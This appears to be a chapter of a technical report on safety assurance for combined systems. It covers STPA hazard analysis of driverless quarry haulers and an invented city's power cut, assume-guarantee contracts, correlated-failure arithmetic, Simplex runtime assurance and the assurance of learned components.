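An assurance case can address only the hazards that somebody has thought of. In a hazard analysis, a group of experts tries to identify them before anyone gets hurt by going through a design in a fixed order and writing down how it could lead to harm. The resulting evidence is unusual because it comes from drawings, specifications and experience rather than observation. If the experts describe a way for four systems to block an ambulance, anyone can follow the steps and check that it could happen. But when they find no such hazard, a reader learns only that this group did not find one using this method.

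### Accidents in which every part works

The older methods look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components, ask how each could fail and trace the effects upwards. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work down to the failures that could combine to cause it. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, trace both methods to the practice of dividing a system into pieces, studying each piece alone and combining the results. This works if the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together, if no feedback loops connect them, and if engineers can examine their interactions two at a time. These conditions often do not hold when engineers are analysing safety.

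One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. These sensors normally also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software engineers had also chosen to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. The false signal arrived while the program was running, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface, even though no component had failed.

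In another of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Ferries carry parked cars with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had both worked correctly, so neither the rental company nor the ferry operator could have found the problem by looking for faults in its own equipment.

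In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) define a systemic failure as one that arises from interactions among a system's components or between the system and its surroundings. Their definition also covers failures of management and regulation, such as a poor decision to allow deployment. They consider failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees "no longer sufficient" for automated driving.

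### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands, receives feedback and keeps an internal picture of what it controls, called its process model. Thomas (2024) describes the lander in these terms in *STPA Introduction*. The software's command to stop the engines was unsafe because the craft was still in the air. The software gave the command because feedback from the legs had made its process model wrongly show the craft on the ground.

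In the first step, analysts list the losses that the people concerned will not accept, such as deaths, damage or a leak of sensitive information. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. For example, "aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation" is a hazard, while "brake failure" is a possible cause of one. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "aircraft must keep the minimum separation". Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and add detail later.

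The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. It shows who can give which commands, whether or not anyone obeys them. Drawing it is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine.

In the third step, analysts ask whether each command could cause a hazard in four cases: if the controller does not give it, if the controller gives it, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. They record each case that could cause a hazard as an unsafe control action, along with the circumstances that make it unsafe.

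The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe control action might happen. The cause could be misleading feedback, a missing requirement, a design error or a broken part. Analysts also look for reasons a correct command might have no effect. This step is the most open-ended of the four. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version, partly because newcomers get stuck on this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

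STPA is harder to apply when nobody is in charge of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over, but no designer has any control over all four systems in the invented city. Their example of controlling a whole system is air traffic control, which keeps aircraft apart when every airline would like to land at Chicago at 5 pm. Drawing the city's control structure for STPA can show that it has no equivalent controller, but someone other than the analyst has to provide one.

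### Driverless haulers in a quarry

The most detailed attempts to adapt STPA come from a quarry where up to eight driverless haulers carry crushed rock between two crushers, alongside a loader and an excavator with human operators. A fleet control server assigns the haulers' missions, and a worker with a handheld remote control can take over one hauler at a time, for example to remove it for repair. *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2018) tried STPA there and reported "certain inadequacies".

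The same team, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, explained the problem a year later in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*. They analysed only the handover between the server and the remote control, listed two losses and four hazards, and identified 15 unsafe control actions in a first brainstorming session. In one of these, the server releases a hauler that nobody has asked for, so it could be moving with no controller connected.

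They then modelled the hauler, the remote control and the server as Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which markers move between circles that represent states, so engineers can run it as a simulation. When they joined the three nets, the simulated hauler ended up in automatic and remote mode at the same time. A real hauler could not do this, but the result led the team to a sequence that could happen. A worker hands a hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again. By then the server may already have commanded the hauler to enter automatic mode. If messages are delayed, the server and the hauler can have different information about who is in control, and the conflicting commands may put the hauler into the wrong state.

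In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat conclude that STPA is "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems". They object that analysts using it consider one command at a time and leave the machines' states out of the diagram, and so miss failures that spread and combinations of commands.

An analyst using ordinary STPA might have found the danger that appeared in the simulation, a request for control made too soon after a handover. STPA's process model is meant to catch disagreements about state, and the third of the method's four prompts covers commands that come out of order. The team's published table considers only a request that comes too late, and rates it harmless. However, the table does not require analysts to consider two commands together, which a simulation does automatically. The simulation covered only one hauler with two states, and the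 team found it hard to show that the combined net was correct.

The team's next proposal deals with the information that analysts need before they start. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, call it SafeSoS and divide the description of a site into three levels:

- The macro level covers the site as a whole, including the weather, the phases of the working day, and people or vehicles that might enter unexpectedly, such as visitors and rescue teams.
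- The meso level covers the messages between systems and the ways in which one system's state depends on another's.
- The micro level covers the inside of a single system, but only the details that matter to the others, such as how a hauler carries out a remote emergency stop.

Analysts then apply guide words from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed in the 1960s. "Late" might mean that a hauler's position arrives after another machine needs it. "More" might mean that the site has more machines than planned, which someone analysing a single machine would have little reason to consider. Baumgart and colleagues report that the process revealed many risks they might otherwise have overlooked, but they do not count these risks or compare the results with those of another method.

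A later study by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, used the meso level to compare two designs for the handover. In one, the remote control sends a request to the server to release the hauler. In the other, it sends the request to the hauler, which then sends one to the server. The second design needs fewer messages, but a faulty hauler could leave the fleet without any request. A more serious flaw in both designs is that there may be a moment, after the server releases the hauler and before the remote control connects, when no emergency stop can reach the hauler. Baumgart and colleagues still found it hard to trace failures through a chain of systems, because each analysis covered only the systems in one diagram.

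A hazard analysis can identify a hazard but recommend a remedy that doesn't address its cause. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat analysed eight systems in an electric quarry, using HAZOP and fault trees instead of STPA. In one entry, a mission is sent to the wrong hauler, which might then drive into an area where people are working. The listed cause is a wrong command from a person that the site management system fails to detect. The recommended remedy is an efficient networking protocol, but this would still deliver the wrong command.

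The quarry is also an easier case than the city. Its server commands the haulers and a site operator oversees everything, so it is close to what Maier calls a directed system of systems. When the analysts found a missing state or confirmation message, they could recommend it to people with the power to add it.

### A power cut in the city

STPA can be applied to the power cut that darkens one district's traffic signals and stops 80 taxis. In this version, the electricity company deliberately disconnects the district on a hot evening, as its rules require, to protect the rest of its network. Each taxi that reaches a dark junction stops and sends a remote assistant a request for permission to cross. Driverless taxis caused a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

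The loss to prevent is a death or injury, including one that a faster ambulance would have prevented. Two hazards could lead to it. Stationary vehicles could leave ambulances without a clear route, or vehicles could cross a dark junction into each other's path. A taxi that waits reduces the risk of a collision but adds to the obstruction. If the taxi company analysed one taxi on its own, it might list only the collision hazard.

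The city's control structure lacks several feedback arrows as well as a controller at the top. The electricity company does not tell the taxi company that the signals are about to go dark. The ambulance dispatchers cannot see where taxis are waiting, and the remote assistants cannot see which streets the ambulances need.

Going through the commands with STPA's four prompts gives a list that includes these unsafe control actions.

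| Command | Prompt | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software tells a taxi to stop and wait | Given | The taxi is in the only lane that an ambulance can use |
| Assistant tells a waiting taxi to move aside | Not given | An ambulance is approaching |
| Assistant permits a taxi to cross | Too late | Traffic has changed since the assistant looked |
| Fleet centre sends taxis into the district | Lasts too long | The signals are already dark |
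| Dispatcher sends an ambulance by its usual route | Given | Waiting taxis block the route |

The fourth step is to look for causes. Suppose ten assistants are on duty and each request takes two minutes. Together they can handle five requests a minute, far more than they need on a normal evening, when 20 arrive in an hour. But if each of the 80 taxis has three dark junctions to cross, the taxis make 240 requests, which take 48 minutes to clear. An engineer looking for failures in the remote help service would find none, because the taxis request help when they should and the assistants work at their normal speed.

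Another cause is the ambulance service's outdated process model. Its software chooses routes using traffic readings from the transport department, but the roadside cameras have lost power, so the latest readings are from just before the power cut, when the streets were clear. A correct command could also have no effect, for instance if an assistant tells a taxi to move aside just as the nearest mobile phone mast runs out of battery.

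These scenarios lead to safety requirements, most of which fall to a particular owner.

| Requirement | Owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi waiting at a dark junction leaves room for an ambulance within one minute | Taxi company | A current list of ambulance routes |
| The fleet centre stops sending taxis into the district within one minute of the signals going dark | Taxi company | Notice of the power cut |
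| The other three organisations get a warning before a deliberate disconnection, and within 30 seconds of any other power cut | Electricity company | A list of the signals on each circuit |
| Traffic readings carry a warning once a camera stops reporting | Transport department | Nothing |
| Dispatchers do not rely on readings that carry this warning | Ambulance service | The warning |
| Every address keeps at least one open route | No single organisation | All of the above |

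Most of these requirements are promises that depend on another organisation's promise, and engineers can write them as contracts. The electricity company would be the least likely to propose its own requirement, because an engineer studying the power network has little reason to think about taxis and the company gains nothing from sending the warning. The analysis identifies who could prevent the hazard, but it gives the other three organisations no way to make the company act.

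The time limits in the table are guesses that the organisations would have to check by simulation or trials. STPA also gives no probabilities. Baumgart and colleagues note that functional safety standards require hazards to be quantified, which STPA does not do directly. The analysis therefore cannot establish the city's claim that a power cut will delay no more than a set share of ambulance journeys, but it can show the organisations what they need to measure.

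### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. For some of these comparisons, they cite presentations at their own workshops. Studies by other groups are mostly favourable to STPA but find smaller differences.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that brakes a car before a collision, and got similar results. Its version of FMEA counted interface errors and incorrect software behaviour as failures, which brings it closer to STPA. A single car is also a fairly easy test for FMEA, because STPA's advantage should be greatest where many controllers interact. For such systems, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA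 over functional hazard analysis.

*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) examines driverless container carriers that share a port's roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, and the two teams took about the same time. They found mostly similar scenarios, perhaps partly because they had exchanged some ideas at the start. The main difference between the methods is that HAZOP analysts look for deviations from the intended behaviour, so they assume that the intended behaviour is harmless, which is not true in the city's power cut.

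McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, scored four methods against a benchmark analysis of a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA's result could equally be due to its analyst's greater skill.

Practitioners' opinions are less clear-cut. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes three one-day workshops held in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry, on driverless haulage, automated underground mining and remote control of a coal plant. Participants tried four methods in a day and rated them out of five. STPA scored 3.83 for overall effectiveness, behind a method that examines how people make decisions (3.96) and ahead of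 a version of FMEA (3.70). It was also the hardest to learn. The gaps are small, participants gave their impressions after little more than an hour with each method, and the follow-up surveys from the haulage workshop are missing. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining parts of several. Many participants liked the control diagram, which one described as a good way to get a team to agree on what it was analysing.

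Studies like these measure how well analyses agree with each other, or how useful people think they are. A better test would be whether analysts who know nothing about a real accident can find its cause. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such tests only STPA found the cause. If other groups could reproduce that result, it would be the best evidence for the method.

The choice of analysts may matter as much as the choice of method. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a different method by comparing participants' analyses with an expert one. Individuals performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's work. The same is probably true of STPA, because its fourth step depends so much on what the analysts know. In the city, the four organisations could analyse the power cut separately and then combine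 their lists. An electricity engineer might know how long the phone masts can run on batteries, and a dispatcher would know which streets are too narrow for an ambulance to pass a parked taxi.

### When a system changes after the analysis

A hazard analysis describes the systems as they were at the time of the analysis. Baumgart and colleagues, in their work on SafeSoS, identify three reasons why a quarry's safety argument may need review. The next site may have different machines and workflows. Conditions at the same site may change, including the weather, the routes and the number of machines. The machines also change, often through software updates. Baumgart and colleagues add that it is usually hard to foresee how a site will evolve.

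The city's systems change too often for anyone to repeat the whole analysis each time. As with an assurance case, it is more practical to record what each scenario assumes and reopen the scenario when an assumption fails. STPA makes this easier because it already links each unsafe control action to the hazards and losses that action could cause. Reopening the right scenarios still requires the organisation that makes a change to realise that the change matters to the other organisations.

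Suppose the taxi company improves its software so that ordinary requests for help fall by half, and cuts the number of assistants on duty from ten to six. Passengers notice no difference on a normal evening, but in a power cut the same 240 requests now take 80 minutes to clear instead of 48. The company has changed no interface and broken no agreement, and it would not normally tell an ambulance service about its staffing. The other three organisations would therefore keep relying on an analysis that assumed ten assistants.

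## Mathematical results on safety in combined systems

A mathematical proof can rule out a danger completely, which no hazard analysis can do. But it too holds only while the systems match its assumptions. In the invented city, many of those assumptions are about other organisations' systems, so a proof is useful there only if an organisation can check its assumptions about those systems.

### Two safe systems that are unsafe together

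In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved that two systems can reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities, meaning things it can do or obtain. A rule lists capabilities that together produce a new one. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything obtainable from *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains no forbidden capabilities. Safety would be compositional if combining two safe sets always gave a safe set.

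The smallest counterexample has three capabilities and one rule. Suppose some parents keep biscuits in a locked cupboard on a high shelf and forbid their children to open it before dinner. One child has a stool and the other has the key. The rule is that the stool and the key together open the cupboard.

- cl({stool}) = {stool}
- cl({key}) = {key}
- cl({stool, key}) = {stool, key, open cupboard}

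A parent who checked each child separately would correctly conclude that neither could get at the biscuits.

The counterexample works because the rule needs two things at once. If every rule needed only one, anything the children could reach together would already be within reach of one of them alone, and combining safe sets would always be safe. Spera acknowledges that the effect was already known in logic and in computer security, where attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI systems assembled from tools and agents. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together. Such steps are common, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to anything forbidden.

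Spera also concludes that better component design cannot fix the problem, which is too strong. The theorem establishes that some pairs of safe systems are unsafe together, but not how many. By the same definitions, a combination of safe systems is safe if no rule draws on both systems. More exactly, it is safe if, whenever cl(*A*) and cl(*B*) together contain all the inputs to a rule, one of them contains all those inputs by itself. Applying the rules to the two closures together then produces nothing new. The parents could arrange this by chaining the key to a desk in another room, which changes one component, although whoever makes the change has to know about the stool.

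A computer with a complete list of capabilities and rules could quickly check any combination by applying the rules until nothing changed, but nobody in the city has such a list. The taxi company can list what its taxis do, but the dangerous rules would combine its capabilities with those of the electricity company, and neither company would know to write them down. The model also leaves out time and quantity, so it could not represent the remote assistants' backlog in the power cut, which builds up only because so many requests arrive at once.

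### Contracts

Organisations can restrict how their systems interact by agreeing on contracts. A contract lists assumptions about a system's surroundings and states what the system guarantees when they hold. The basic rule for using contracts is assume-guarantee reasoning. If system *M* guarantees *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy *A*, and system *N* always satisfies *A*, then *M* and *N* running together guarantee *G*. Engineers can verify *M* without seeing the inside of *N*, and can later replace *N* with anything else that satisfies *A*.

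Written as contracts, two of the requirements from the power-cut analysis might read as follows.

- Electricity company: if its list of the signals on each circuit is current, it sends a warning within 30 seconds of a power cut.
- Taxi company: if a warning arrives within 35 seconds of a power cut, its fleet centre stops sending taxis into the district within 60 seconds of the cut.

If the phone network delivers messages within five seconds, the electricity company's guarantee meets the taxi company's assumption. The combined contract then guarantees that, if the list is current and the network delivers on time, the fleet centre stops sending taxis within 60 seconds of any power cut. In general, when the second system depends on the first, the combined contract keeps both guarantees. It assumes whatever the first system assumed, plus any part of the second system's assumption that the first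 system's guarantee does not meet. Here, that part is the speed of the phone network, and the network belongs to a fifth organisation.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set out four conditions for combining the contracts of two AI agents when one hands work to the other. The work must be in the format the receiver expects. The sender's guarantee, together with whatever is true of the handover, must satisfy the receiver's assumptions. The sender must not be allowed to do anything the receiver's rules prohibit. If the sender breaks a minor rule and recovers, the state it recovers to must still suit the receiver.

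Contracts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose the taxi company guarantees accurate position reports if the signals work properly, and the transport department guarantees working signals if the reports are accurate. Both organisations could honour these contracts while the reports were wrong and the signals were failing, since neither condition would be met. One solution is for each side to guarantee correct behaviour for the next second provided that the other has behaved correctly up to now, and for somebody to check separately that both start correctly.

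Contracts suit systems with divided ownership because either company can check that the two contracts are compatible without seeing the other's software. To confirm that the other company's guarantees are true, it needs evidence from that company or an outside assessor whom both accept. Contracts also protect only against interactions that somebody thought to write down. Neither contract above mentions remote assistants, so the taxi company could still cut the number of assistants without breaching its contract.

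### Certificates that systems compare when they connect

The city's organisations could negotiate their contracts in advance, but *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) dealt with systems that first connect in operation, such as cars from different makers that coordinate at a crossroads. Safety standards called for engineers to specify every interaction before the assessment, which is impossible if they do not know what their system will connect to. These arrangements also have no central system with information about all the others that could coordinate the connection.

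Trapp and a colleague, Schneider, had developed conditional safety certificates for this situation. During development, engineers write and assess several possible guarantees for a system, from strong to weak. For each guarantee, they list what it requires of other systems and what the system must confirm for itself while running. When two systems connect, they compare certificates and activate the strongest guarantees whose conditions hold. Engineers have already done the difficult safety analysis by then, so the systems only have to evaluate the conditions.

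A certificate for a traffic signal that an ambulance is approaching might look like this.

| Guarantee | Demand on the ambulance | What the signal confirms for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Green for the ambulance within 20 seconds | Position accurate to 5 metres, sent every second | Its lights and cameras work |
| Red in all other directions within 40 seconds | Position accurate to 50 metres, sent every 5 seconds | Its lights work |
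| No priority | None | None |

If tall buildings block the ambulance's satellite reception, it can guarantee accuracy only to within 50 metres, and the signal falls back to the weaker guarantee. A certificate could also have revealed the new siren in the earlier example. If the taxis' guarantee had required a particular type of siren, and ambulances had transmitted their siren type, each taxi would have detected at the first encounter that the guarantee no longer applied. However, someone would have had to think of listing the siren, and the taxi would still have needed a safe fallback.

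The conditions are all yes-or-no, so a position error of 5.1 metres, for instance, would count the same as no position at all. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) consider yes-or-no conditions a significant limitation in uncertain traffic. They built a probabilistic alternative for a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles behind a human driver. It combines speed, distance, sensor quality and a check on whether camera images resemble the training data, and places the convoy in one of six states from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". This uses more of the available information but makes the result harder for another owner to verify. The transport department could test a claim of 5-metre accuracy against its own cameras, but to test a claim that the ambulance is 97% likely to be safe, it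 would need to examine the model that produced the number.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

The results so far treat a guarantee as either holding or not. Real systems fail occasionally, and the effect of combining them depends on whether they fail at the same time.

Suppose the taxis' driving software misses an ambulance in 1% of encounters, and the company adds a second detector that also misses 1%. If the failures are independent, both miss the same ambulance with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If they have correlation *r*, and each fails with probability *p*, then

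P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the covariance of the two failures. With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the probability is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.0011 (roughly 1 in 920). This is about eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent.

Ordinary weather could produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, when each detector misses about 32% of ambulances, and each misses about 0.7% otherwise. Each then misses about 1% overall, and the correlation is about 0.1, even though the failures are independent within each kind of weather. When the two failure rates differ, *r* can also understate how far the failures overlap. If one detector misses 1% and the other 10%, *r* cannot exceed about 0.3, even if the worse detector fails every time the better one does.

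The same correlation is harmless, or even helpful, when both systems have to work. In the example above, both detectors succeed with probability 0.9811, compared with 0.9801 under independence, because more of their failures coincide. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore distinguish between chains, in which every part must work, and redundant designs, in which one part covers for another. When parts are positively correlated, multiplying their success rates gives a cautious estimate for a chain, but multiplying their failure rates makes a redundant design look safer than it is.

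The owners cannot estimate *r* by testing the systems separately, however many tests they run. They have to test both systems on the same large set of encounters. In 1,000 joint encounters, they should expect 0.1 double failures if the systems are independent and 1.1 if *r* = 0.1, so seeing one double failure or none would hardly distinguish the two cases. In 10,000 encounters, they should expect 1 or 11. Without such data, they should be suspicious of any shared component. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when at least one of two copies of the same language model failed a task, both failed it 90% of the time.

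### Bounding reliability without assuming independence

For a chain of reliable parts, it's easy to estimate overall reliability without assuming that failures are independent. Suppose the electricity company's warning goes out on time in 99% of power cuts, the phone network delivers 98% of warnings on time, and the taxi company acts correctly on 99% of those that arrive. Multiplying these rates gives 96.05% for the whole chain. Adding the failure rates instead gives 4%, so the chain works at least 96% of the time however the failures are related.

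Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, apply the same principle to sequences of AI agents. They set a risk budget for the whole sequence, then use an algorithm to choose the agents and divide the budget among them so that the worst loss within that budget is as low as possible. Their proof that this wastes little of the budget assumes that the agents' losses are independent, but adding up the risks is valid without that assumption. The algorithm also tests each agent on the outputs of the agents before it, and the city would need to do something similar. The taxi company's 99% has to be based on power cuts, when its own fleet centre may be running on batteries, because a figure from ordinary evenings would not support the total.

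Adding failure rates stops working when the parts are weaker. For four systems that each work 75% of the time, the failure rates add up to 100%, and the guaranteed minimum for all four working together is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues recover a useful minimum by measuring some of the combinations:

1. Record how often each system works, how often each pair works on the same task and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
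2. Put a confidence interval around each of these frequencies, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be right at once.
3. Consider every pattern of joint success and failure consistent with the intervals, and use a linear program (a standard optimisation method) to find the one in which all the systems work together least often.

The result is a minimum that holds for any kind of correlation, provided the tasks themselves are independent draws from the same mix. Measuring only pairs can leave a wide range for how often all the systems work together. In one example, three systems each work 60% of the time and each pair works together 46.5% of the time. All three could then work together on anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of tasks.

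They applied the method to 717 tasks that four copies of one model had attempted. From the results for single systems and pairs, they could guarantee that all four succeeded together on at least 24.6% of the tasks. Adding the results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, and an ordinary lower confidence limit based on that count would be about 50%. Organisations that can test the whole arrangement should therefore do so, and the method is for those that can test only some of the combinations.

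Fitting a statistical model of the correlations to the pairs can give wrong results. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which a standard model matched every single system and every pair but was wrong about all three together. Its lower limit should have been correct 95% of the time, but in simulations it was correct 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the model's uncertainty around the wrong value.

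These guarantees apply only to the mix of tasks, the software versions and the arrangement of systems that produced the data. The city's systems change every eight or nine days, so the four organisations would need to run more than 80 joint trials a day to collect 717 between changes. If each trial had to include a power cut, they could not do this outside a simulator.

Another of their methods needs much less cooperation, because an observer only has to know whether the whole arrangement worked each time. To test whether it works more than 80% of the time, the observer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the chance of success, given everything that had happened before, never exceeded 80%, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The observer can therefore check the score as often as they like and stop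 when it reaches 20. A residents' group could do this with ambulance arrival times. But a score of 20 is evidence only that the chance of success was above 80% at some point. Later failures don't change this conclusion, and in one test the software rightly kept it through 340 consecutive failures. The result would not apply to the arrangement after its next update.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance relies less on predictions about a complicated system because a simpler one can take over from it. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified before a limit is broken. If the monitor waits until a car is two metres from a wall at 50 kilometres an hour, even verified brakes cannot prevent a crash. Engineers therefore identify a set of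 states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe, and the monitor has to switch before the system leaves that set.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of Simplex that protects cars when a learned system fails to detect an obstacle. That version's safety layer detects obstacles from laser measurements, using geometry and no machine learning. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it also makes the car stop for harmless objects beside the road.

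In the new design, when the learned planner proposes an unsafe plan, the safety layer can send back the limit that the plan would break and request another. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the check, and otherwise brakes. The proof is short because every action the car takes either has passed a sound check or is the verified fallback.

Passing information from the learned components to the safety layer is riskier, and standards normally forbid it. Bansal and colleagues allow it only from functions that neither feed the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it, such as lane detection. They exclude earlier processing stages that feed the detector, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and the layer meant to catch its mistakes. They prove that if lane detection is correct, a failure of the obstacle detector alone cannot cause a collision.

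In ten simulated runs of each design, cars without a safety layer hit an undetected obstacle in their lane every time, and cars with either safety layer never did. When the obstacle was in the next lane, cars with the older safety layer completed the route in one of ten runs, and cars with the new one did so in seven. In a separate simulator, asking for a new plan let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. The tests were small and included no other traffic, and the two kinds of communication were never tested together.

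The proof also uses a weak notion of independence. Neither detector may feed the other, but they can share sensors, and in the simulation a single driving model produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections. Glare on a camera could affect both. If the car misses an obstacle and also places it in the wrong lane, the older design still brakes, while the new one may only ease off the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the new design is riskier than the old one when both functions fail, and treat the case as outside both designs' guarantees. Correlation between the failures makes this case more common, so an assurer who wants the total risk has to include it.

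The proof also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away. The taxi company can monitor its own sensors, but it cannot control how ambulances move. The taxis' fallback is to stop, which may block an ambulance during a power cut. To prevent that, the taxis' set of safe states would have to exclude standing on an ambulance route for more than a minute. The company would then have to verify a fallback that pulls over safely, which is much harder than verifying one that brakes.

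### Whether to trust learned components

Simplex requires no proof about the learned part of a system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that critical components require near-complete understanding, which is not feasible for machine learning, so engineers should trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler "guards". They contrast this with trying to assure the learned components themselves.

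They argue that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even. An airliner's critical systems must fail less than about once in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. Conventional engineering avoids the need for such long testing because engineers can give reasons to believe that a system has no serious faults. With strong confidence of that kind, *n* hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. This may not apply to a learned component, because nobody can give comparable reasons why it works.

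Using two learned components does not solve the problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to claim that if each fails once in 10,000 demands, both will fail together only once in 100 million. They argue that some scenes are hard for any system to interpret and that there is no feasible way to validate that failures are independent. By the formula for correlated failure, with *p* = 0.0001 and *r* = 0.1, both fail about once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times more often than under independence. The same correlation raises the joint failure rate only elevenfold at *p* = 0.01, so the more reliable the components are, the more the claim depends on their correlation, which nobody can measure.

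Other researchers try to assure learned components directly. Several groups adapt the traditional process by writing requirements for the component, listing its hazards and choosing training data to cover them. Others try to prove that small changes to an image cannot change what a network recognises. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the first approach good practice but do not think it gives enough assurance. They object that the proofs do not yet scale to the networks in self-driving cars, and that a network can be robust to small changes and still misidentify what is in the image.

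The best argument for direct assurance is that simple guards perceive little. A guard without machine learning may brake as hard for a cardboard box as for a child. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests that found automatic emergency braking somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A learned system could detect danger earlier and respond more gently.

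They accept this and propose layers like those in a nuclear power station, where a limiting system is designed to keep the plant within bounds so that the shutdown system rarely has to act. In a car, a learned safety system would reduce the number of emergencies, and a conventional backup would deal with the rest. The safety argument would then need only a modest claim about the learned system. This compromise is convincing where a conventional backup can recognise every serious hazard, but they do not establish that one can do so on a city street.

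The case for guards is stronger when different organisations own the systems. The taxi company may not want to share the training data and test results that serve as evidence about its learned siren detector, and this evidence goes out of date with each fortnightly update. A rule that no taxi may stand on an ambulance route for more than a minute can stay the same for years, and the ambulance service could read it and check it against its own records.

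Recognising an ambulance in traffic is harder to reduce to a rule, but the city could change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track, so it doesn't need sophisticated perception. Likewise, every ambulance could broadcast its position by radio, and a conventional receiver in each taxi could pick up the signal without machine learning. The taxi company would then depend on the ambulance service to keep the transmitters working, but anyone with a receiver could check whether they worked.

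## Mathematical results on fairness in combined systems

Fairness is hard to check because it depends on how a system treats one person compared with another. When several organisations share a decision, each can compare only the people it deals with, and only on its own part of the outcome. Mathematicians have found that fair parts do not, in general, make a fair whole, and that the unfairness can be slight or total depending on how the parts connect.

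### Individual and group fairness

A classifier is a rule, usually a program, that sorts people into outcomes such as "offer a loan" and "refuse". Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition of individual fairness that needs a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. Let *D*(*u*, *v*) be the distance between person *u* and person *v* on this measure, from 0 to 1, and let *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ be their chances of acceptance. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

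|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

Individual fairness requires that the difference in how two people are treated not exceed the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A fixed pass mark breaks this rule because the chance of a loan jumps from zero just below the mark to 100% just above it. An individually fair lender therefore has to decide borderline cases partly at random.

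Group fairness compares averages. A general version, conditional parity, requires that among people with the same qualification *z*, the chance of acceptance is the same in any two protected groups *a* and *a*′:

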